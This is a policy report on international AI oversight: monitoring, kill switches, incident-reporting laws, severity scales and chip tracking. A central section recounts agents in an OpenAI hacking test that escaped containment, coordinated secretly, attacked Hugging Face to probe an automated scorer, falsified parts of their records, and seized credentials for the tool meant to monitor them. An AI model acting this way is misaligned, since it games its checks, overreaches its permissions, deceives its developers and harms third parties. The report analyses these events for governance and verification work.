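# International technical measures for frontier AI: monitoring, information-sharing, shutdown mechanisms and emergency channels

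## The four measures and the systems they apply to

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and software, analyse data and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. A small number of companies build them, nearly all in the United States and China. Governments and the companies fear misuse, for instance by someone who wants to break into computer networks or make a biological weapon. They also fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and the operators cannot promptly stop it. A model trained in one country can run in a second and do damage in a third, so some of the proposed remedies are international. The four technical ones are monitoring, information-sharing, shutdown mechanisms, and emergency channels between developers and states.

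### How developers make and run a frontier model

Training a large model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the developer (the company or laboratory that trains the model and controls its first copies) does it on graphics processing units or similar chips designed for AI. The chips sit in a data centre, a building with enough electricity, cooling and internal cabling for thousands of them to work as one machine. HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, an article on an early proposal for controls on chips, puts the number of chips needed at tens or hundreds of thousands.

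The training run comes next. The model is a fixed arrangement of calculations with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out random. Software feeds in a stretch of text, the model predicts the next word fragment (a "token"), and the software nudges the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats across trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further on tasks with checkable answers and on ratings of its replies, which turns a text predictor into a system that follows instructions and uses tools.

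A common rule of thumb for the first and usually larger part is C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of weights in use for each token and D the number of tokens. For example, a hypothetical model that uses a trillion weights for each token and is trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A chip of Nvidia's H100 generation can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second but in practice achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that, so 100,000 of them would need about three million seconds, or five weeks.

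Training produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive. To run the model, an operator loads the file into the memory of about 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training takes weeks at a site that is hard to hide, but a copy of the model can run on a few racks of equipment almost anywhere. This difference in scale causes much of the difficulty in controlling AI across borders.

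To serve the model to the public, the developer loads many copies onto its own servers or a cloud company's and sends each user's request to a free copy. When the model works as an agent, a surrounding program called a harness passes its commands to a browser, a terminal or another firm's systems, using the passwords and keys the user has supplied. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. They cannot withdraw such an open-weight model after release because they do not control the machines that run it.

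An outsider could observe or intervene at several points along this path. Chip sales leave commercial records. A large data centre draws a lot of power, and its owner can disconnect it. During the training run, an inspector could check records of what the chips are computing against the declared work. Between training and release, testers can carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. Once the model is in service, the developer can monitor requests and agents' actions, and can block an account or withdraw the model. The early points are easier for a foreign government to reach, but they reveal only that somebody is computing on a large scale. Evidence of what a model actually does comes from the later points, and the developer holds nearly all of it.

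### What each measure does

Monitoring is the repeated or continuous observation of chips, training runs or model behaviour to detect problems. OpenAI rebuilt its alarm system after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an AI monitor now reads the agents' chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it acts, and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the company made that judgement already knowing how the attack unfolded.

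The party that does the monitoring is seldom the only one that needs the results. Information-sharing means that developers regularly give governments test methods, test results, declarations and incident reports, and that governments share these with each other. In November 2026, for example, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that a new dialogue between the two countries would share methods for testing AI. Methods are probably the easiest to share. A competitor who saw a particular model's test results would learn how good the model is, and perhaps where it is weak.

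A shutdown mechanism, or kill switch, is a prepared means of quickly stopping a model or the equipment it runs on. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, trace the idea to industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. With AI there are many places to put the switch, and at each of them the action can be narrow or broad: an operator might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, block one network address or a great many. (A circuit breaker is narrower still. It automatically blocks a particular output or action and leaves the rest running.)

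Something close to a full shutdown has already happened in the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein, explains that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so in practice the models became unavailable everywhere. Such an order stops the service but does not destroy the weights, so the developer can start the service again.

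An emergency channel is an agreed line for urgent messages about an incident. Each end needs a named point of contact, an office or officer with the duty to receive a message, check that it is genuine and act on it. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up such a channel for AI incidents. Routine information-sharing can wait for the next meeting and go through lawyers, but an emergency message may concern an attack that is still going on.

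Suppose an agent is attacking a hospital's computers from rented servers in another country. Feldgoise and colleagues list what somebody has to know before ordering a shutdown: where the incident originates, the least disruptive way to halt it, who controls that intervention, how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The shutdown itself may be the simplest step. Only monitoring can locate the source and later confirm that the agent has stopped. The government of the hospital's country should have learned beforehand, through information-sharing, who runs the servers and what they can switch off. The emergency channel lets that government reach the right person in the middle of the night and be believed.

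Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, tells Hall much the same thing in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. He says that a local cut-off is technically trivial and that existing security tools could contain a rogue system as long as the defenders know where it is running. He thinks a global cut-off is "almost impossible". The measures can also interfere with one another. A developer that expects a shutdown order whenever it reports a problem has a reason to report fewer problems, which would weaken the information-sharing that the other three measures depend on.

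### Who can see and control what

Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic know more about their own models than anyone else does. Each has the training records, the test results and the logs of what its agents do, and can stop every copy of a model as long as nobody else has the weights. If someone steals the weights, the developer loses most of this advantage. Developers know far less about their rivals' models.

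Chip and cloud companies know less about frontier models than the developers do, but more about the hardware. Chatham House, the London policy institute, names Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as the makers of the chips, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft as suppliers of the infrastructure. A chip company knows its customers, though not necessarily where the chips go after a resale. A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many they rent and for how long. It can disconnect a customer, but it does not normally inspect what the customer computes. Google both builds frontier models and rents out computing power, so it has a developer's and a cloud provider's information about its own models.

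National governments have legal force but comparatively little ability to examine AI models. According to Chatham House, they lack the computing resources, expertise and legal authority to evaluate a private company's models independently or to compel disclosure, so their regulators rely on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Washington's June order to Anthropic stopped two models worldwide under an export law, even though the US government still had little power to look inside a model. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that US officials could not lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system quickly, and that if the firms involved did not act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Most other governments are in a weaker position because no frontier developer answers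 to them.

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models and advise on their risks, exist partly to fix this. Britain founded its institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023 with £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than major laboratories spend in a week. An institute can test only what a developer lets it test. Because it has technical staff and sometimes early access to models, it is the natural place for another government to send technical questions. If it finds a danger, it still needs a minister, a court or the developer to act.

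International bodies hold no chips and train no frontier models. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and the OECD, the G20 and others have worked on shared guidelines, but Chatham House believes none of this has yet produced substantial progress. The European Union is a partial exception because it can pass binding law, but it has few frontier developers of its own to regulate. The two leading powers are the obstacle to verification, meaning checks that do not rest on trust. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty.

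### From Bletchley to the autumn of 2026

International discussion of frontier models in particular took shape at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and resolved to support a network of scientific research on safety. The declaration contains no company commitments, but four major developers agreed during the summit to open their systems to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had yet to give the British institute that access by late April 2024.

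The companies made broader promises at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen firms signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai, among the signatories. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how it will stay below them. If it cannot stay below them, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Leaders of ten countries and the European Union, but not China, made a separate declaration on the same day, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records.

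Newspapers referred to the sentence about not developing a model as a kill switch. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, used the phrase but pointed out that the pledge had no legal weight and no specific thresholds. The label was also misleading because the companies had promised to hold back a model that they themselves judged too dangerous, not to build a device for stopping one that was already running and out of control.

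By the autumn of 2026, politicians were discussing kill switches. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require certain companies to maintain a technical ability to shut down their systems. Hall reports that in September Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark suggested making kill switches mandatory. Later that month, the US and China agreed on an incident channel, which Chatham House's description of stalled diplomacy does not take into account. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

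Each measure can be assessed by what it involves, how another party could check it, and whether it works with today's technology. The Seoul pledge is reasonably clear about what it involves: a company writes down thresholds, tests its model against them, and stops if the model crosses one. But it gives other parties almost no way to check compliance. Each company sets its own thresholds, may withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, and shares those details with its home government "as appropriate", so a foreign government would have to take the company's word. With today's technology, a company can certainly decline to release a model, but it is harder to know whether the model has crossed a threshold, because that depends on how good the tests are.

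## Deciding what counts as a serious incident

The companies at Seoul promised to set thresholds for holding a model back. Governments also need a threshold for issuing an alert, because officials who receive one, or who can order a shutdown, must know which events call for action. The EU, California and New York have each written such a threshold into law. In the broad sense, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm, comes close to it, or acts outside its developer's control, and none of the three laws covers all of these cases.

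### The definitions in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains two duties to report serious incidents, one in Article 73 for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and one in Article 55 for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means frontier models. Providers of frontier models must notify the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

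For frontier models, the Act requires a report "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply, sets four deadlines for the initial report, depending on the kind of event. Signatories must then update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

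California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. (A model with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would just qualify.) It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or bodily injury, either from the theft or alteration of a model's weights or from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single event. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such deception.

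New York's RAISE Act repeats these four categories almost word for word. The main difference in the New York State Senate's text is that the reporting period is shorter and starts sooner.

| Law or code, and status in December 2026 | Type of event | Threshold | Deadline for first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Serious incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate |
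| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, in use) | Disruption of critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible | 2 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | Serious | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | One person | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code of Practice | Other harm to health, rights, property or the environment | Serious harm, or any infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | As above |
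| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | Injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
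| Both state laws | Critical safety incident with imminent danger | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |

The European rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect shortly before that date, postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it does not directly affect Article 55 or Article 73. But it does cover the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has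 little to apply to until the end of 2027.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual summary of incidents on 1 January 2027. New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the bill Governor Hochul signed on 27 March, takes effect the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A large developer that fails to report under the Act risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties are small for large developers, which by the law's definition have annual revenue above $500 million.

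When each deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that investigates slowly gains time. New York's 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The Code's deadlines begin when a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, or suspects so "with reasonable likelihood". Under all three, no deadline starts for a developer that doesn't know what its model is doing.

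### Harm, near misses and capability

Most triggers in the table depend on harm. These triggers are useful across borders because a hospital or power company knows its systems have failed whether or not the developer admits anything. But they take effect late and can miss events that any security officer would call an emergency. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, SB 53's clause on weights would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to death or injury. In Europe, the same theft would start the Code's five-day reporting period.

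Near misses give earlier warning than serious incidents and are much more common. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It asks for data on near misses only as background to a report on a serious incident, so a near miss alone does not have to be reported. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log every case of agent misbehaviour and investigate the worst. It had already documented dozens of cases across the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). Regulators would need a way to sort these cases if they received all of them, but without any they could not tell whether a developer had few cases that year or had failed to look for them.

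A near-miss rule also relies on companies to volunteer embarrassing information. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether that will hold in practice.

Measured capability is the earliest trigger. A developer tests a model, finds that it can, for instance, break into well-defended networks unaided, and notifies someone before anything has gone wrong. SB 53 has a weak version of this, requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But a capability trigger doesn't account for containment. A dangerous model gets the same score whether its test environment is well built or leaky. The trigger also depends on the test being finished, and in July 2026 things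 went wrong during the test itself.

### What a severity scale would need

A single threshold sorts events only into reportable and not reportable, which is too crude for deciding who should be alerted immediately. The nuclear industry has used a graded scale since 1990, when the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). It runs from 1 to 7, with 0 for events of no safety significance, and each step represents a roughly tenfold increase in severity. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". Three Mile Island was rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima were both rated 7.

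Assessors rate an event on three criteria and take the highest result. The criteria are harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside the plant, and "defence in depth", meaning how many layers of protection failed even if nothing escaped. An event can reach level 3 on defence in depth alone. Assessors gave that rating to a 2002 event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, although no radiation escaped. Workers had found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the coolant.

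An AI scale could borrow this structure fairly directly. It would rate harm to people and property. It would also rate how far the system got, meaning whether it left its test environment, moved through the developer's network, entered someone else's computers, or copied its own weights outside the developer's control. Finally, it would rate what protection was left, including whether the operators could still stop the system.

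Defining the levels would be harder. Nuclear engineers can measure a release in becquerels, but there is no agreed unit for an AI agent's reach. Counting machines or accounts is a poor measure, since one administrator's password may matter more than a thousand ordinary ones. Licensing documents also describe a reactor's layers of protection, whereas a developer's containment changes from month to month and outsiders rarely see the design. INES excludes deliberate attacks. An AI scale could hardly do the same, because the victim of a hacking agent may not know for days whether a person sent it.

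The other difficulty is rating an incident quickly. Japanese regulators provisionally rated Fukushima a 4 on 12 March 2011, a 5 on 18 March and a 7 on 12 April. INES is meant for informing the public how bad an event was, not for directing the emergency response. Plant operators use separate, quicker alert classes to decide whom to call. An incident rating system for AI would need both a rough class that a duty officer can assign from what is visible in the first hour and a considered rating that investigators can revise later.

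### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent. In the test, called ExploitGym, agents try to break into practice software. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it relied on a sealed environment to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

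METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a containment failure in which about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented a check on how answers were obtained.

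OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to 11–13 July. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* cites Hugging Face for a longer duration of five days. It also cites OpenAI for a total of roughly 17,600 hostile actions and access to four accounts on four other public services.

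OpenAI had several warnings. On 26 May agents in training reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, and around that time a team noticed both the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call responders advised against stopping the run as unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the package service. They rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day the agents were back on the internet.

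Hugging Face, the victim, went public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in and said that the company had told the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. It made the connection on 20 July and announced it on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

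OpenAI learned the truth through a separate set of events on its own research computers. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd behaviour around the package service. Agents in one test had broken out of their container and taken control of the machine it ran on. In another test, agents running a different unreleased model found keys that the earlier attackers had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. They then reached OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also opened connections that may have exposed a small part of the internal network to the internet. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert and three minutes after an agent had solved its assigned challenge.

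METR could not examine any of this, because OpenAI put 19 July outside the investigation's scope. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, so long that they left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, although METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. Readers who commented on the LessWrong forum's copy thought the investigation was far too narrow. One proposed that the law should compel an outside investigation once an incident passes a set severity, which would require somebody to define the levels.

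### How each definition classifies the case

The break-in at Hugging Face was probably not a serious incident under the AI Act's definition. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and the loss of code and passwords would be hard to classify as serious harm to property. A lawyer might argue that the clause on fundamental rights applies if the private files contained personal data.

The Code's five-day category fits much better, since it explicitly covers cyberattacks and doesn't require injury. OpenAI has signed the Code and had good reason to suspect its own models by 20 July, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI could reply that the Code's glossary gives precedence to the Act's definitions, so a breach counts only if it also causes a harm listed in the Act. It could add that the Act regulates models on the European market, while the model that did most of the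 damage was for internal use. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol weakens this second argument. It was a commercial product, although the test version ran with reduced safeguards, and one of its agents also ran code on a Hugging Face production system.

In California, whether the attack must be reported depends on the deception clause, because the attack injured nobody and neither account suggests damage anywhere near a billion dollars. METR found that the agents had researched ways to falsify their own records, and that roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages. The exemption for tests seems not to apply, since ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking rather than deceit. But the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is unclear whether that amounts to subverting the developer's monitoring, or whether it shows "materially increased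 catastrophic risk". A cautious company would report the incident, but one that preferred to keep quiet would have a respectable legal argument. Because California exempts these reports from its public-records law, outsiders may never learn whether a company filed one.

The deadline is also uncertain. It is 4 August if the fifteen days run from 20 July, but mid-August if the incident is the deception and OpenAI discovered it only when investigators read the transcripts at the end of July. New York's law would raise the same doubts about deception. Its deadline would be 23 July if the facts known on 20 July were enough for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred.

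The definitions disagree even more about the events of 19 July, which caused no known harm outside OpenAI. A trigger based on harm would not cover them. The Code does not require an outside victim, and a developer would have had to report a serious breach of its own systems by 24 July. SB 53 is again ambiguous, because the agents gained control largely with a forged credential, which deceives a computer but may not count as deceiving "the frontier developer". On an INES-style scale, 19 July might rank above the break-in for loss of protection, because the agents held credentials for the tool that was supposed to catch them. OpenAI treats the two as separate chains of events, but an assessor could reasonably count them as one incident because the later agents used keys that the earlier ones had left behind.

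The time it took to identify the source of the break-in delayed every one of these clocks. Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in that included the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI had the records of what its agents had done. The companies connected the two only on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them after the break-in. A government in Hugging Face's position would have known about the damage but not who caused it, which affects whether it could usefully warn another state.

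A trigger based on near misses would have changed the timing most. Responders found the administrator takeover on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials, which suggests they knew then that agents were behind it. If they did, and if the takeover had counted as a serious breach, the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July. OpenAI is now writing internal triggers of roughly this kind, graded by severity, for agents that try to get round their boundaries, coordinate without permission or defeat another company's security. These triggers would bring in OpenAI's own specialists, and its plan provides for telling affected parties "where appropriate".

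## Finding and counting the chips

A reporting rule reaches only the developers that the authorities already know about. To find the others, or to check a declaration (a party's formal statement of the chips, data centres, training runs or models it has), a government has to start with the hardware, because somebody has to make the chips, ship them, house them and supply them with electricity. No count will be perfect, so it helps to know how many missing chips would matter.

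### The smallest hidden facility worth finding

The length of a training run is t = C / (n × r × u), where C is the number of operations in the run, n is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each chip can do in a second, and u is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total. They would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's SB 53 applies, in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With fewer chips, the run would take proportionally longer.

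| Chips | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time if better methods need a tenth of the operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days | 3 days |
| 50,000 | 70 megawatts | 58 days | 6 days |
| 8,000 | 11 megawatts | 12 months | 36 days |
| 800 | 1.1 megawatts | 10 years | 12 months |

(The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and the cooling, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100.)

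A secret project has to finish while its result is still useful. If that means finishing within a year, it needs about 8,000 chips, which would fit in one large warehouse. In practice it would need more, because developers use a lot of computing power on experiments and failed runs before one succeeds.

The number of chips needed also falls over time. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds every year, the same project would need about 900 chips in two years and 300 in three. Faster chips would reduce the number further. An inspectorate that can tolerate a few thousand missing chips today would therefore soon have to lower that limit.

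### Production records, registries and inspections

Manufacturers' records are the obvious place to begin. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. An auditor could add up what these plants have made, subtract what owners have scrapped, and compare the result with what customers say they hold. This would give a total and a list of first buyers. The main drawback is the loss of confidentiality, since a company's chip orders reveal its plans. The companies hold these records, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in use.

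A secret chip plant is a smaller worry than a secret data centre. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, says extra manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Scher and Thiergart think tracking the rare lithography machines that print the finest circuits could prevent covert production for years.

Resale is the weak point in these records, because a buyer can pass chips on through shell companies or report them as broken. If five million chips exist and the records correctly place 99 per cent of them, the other 50,000 would still fill six hidden facilities of the size above. The actual gap is probably much bigger. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) gives an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts each, that would be about a million chips of the H100's class,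 or a smaller number of newer ones. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) already described active underground markets. Records kept by Nvidia and its suppliers also would not cover chips designed and made in China.

A chip registry is meant to track each chip after its first sale. Every chip has a serial number, its owner tells a central regulator where it is, and the entry is updated when the chip changes hands. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to set up. It would require little paperwork, but a foreign intelligence service could use a complete register to choose targets. No international registry exists yet. If there were no other checks, owners could easily cheat by leaving a chip out or keeping the entry for a chip that has gone somewhere else.

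Registries therefore need inspectors. In the low-tech scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, each country reports its AI data centres, counts the chips in them and keeps the registry current. Foreign or international inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the registered chips is there. If the parties fear that a country will move chips between visits, they add cameras and controls at the perimeter, as under some nuclear agreements.

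A small team with a list of serial numbers could check a very large stock of chips by random sampling. Suppose a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 8,000 of them. The chance that a random sample of k chips includes none of the missing ones is 0.992ᵏ, which drops below 5 per cent at about 375 chips. This works as long as the inspectors pick the sample and the operator has no time to move chips between sites or copy labels. One missing chip might be a clerical error, so the inspectors would have to follow up before accusing anyone.

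Sampling cannot find chips that were never on the list. The other serious drawback is political, because a government has to let foreigners into buildings that may also serve its banks or armed forces. Scher and Thiergart consider the scheme technically feasible today, but nobody runs such a scheme across borders.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Satellite images and electricity records are the only evidence in this section that a government can gather without the other side's cooperation. Photographs show construction, substations and cooling equipment. Thermal images and grid data show roughly how much power a site uses. States that already have satellites can gather this evidence now at little extra cost, and can add informants and cyber-espionage.

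The method works well for the largest sites. A building that draws 140 megawatts uses as much electricity as a small city and needs power lines large enough to carry it. But a site that draws 11 megawatts could be mistaken for a factory, or for one of the tens of thousands of ordinary data centres around the world. From above, a hall full of AI chips looks much like a hall full of web servers. Scher and Thiergart think that searching for data centres may be effective if the sites of concern hold more than 50,000 chips, but they would not rely on it for smaller ones.

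Distributed training makes the search harder still, because chips at several sites can work on the same run and exchange results over long-distance links. If 8,000 chips were split evenly among ten sites, each site would draw about 1.1 megawatts. The slower links make training somewhat less efficient, but a government with a strong motive might accept that. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart want to track chips from the factory onwards and treat the search for secret buildings as a supplement. I agree with that ordering and would add only whistleblowers, whom they also recommend, because 8,000 chips need technicians, who might reveal the site.

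### Customers who rent their chips

A company can train a model without owning any chips by renting them from a cloud provider in another country. A registry doesn't identify the user of the chips, but the provider can. Finding out who ultimately owns the customer takes more work.

The United States made that work compulsory in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not import. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre that they know will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres and exporters must check their customers' direct and indirect ownership. The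 rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to companies there that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the sender meets reporting requirements.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the threshold equals 750 such chips. They would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations. But smaller runs matter too. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature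 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which 750 chips could do in five months.

The rule adds together data centres that operate as a linked whole, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. A customer could still avoid it by renting from unconnected providers, or through an intermediary with no visible Chinese owner. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

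SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It expects that Chinese laboratories may move their training home and use foreign data centres mainly to run finished models. That might help slow them down, but it would make chips harder to count, because training would move from providers subject to US rules to sites that Washington can barely see. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security required some licence applicants to list remote users in China and other countries, and to have a laboratory test each shipment. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the licence terms for Nvidia's H200 chips are hard to audit after the chips reach China.

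### Timing a chip's reply

A chip can also help prove where it is. A server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most five to travel each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so the true distance is usually shorter. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer unless something else replies in its place.

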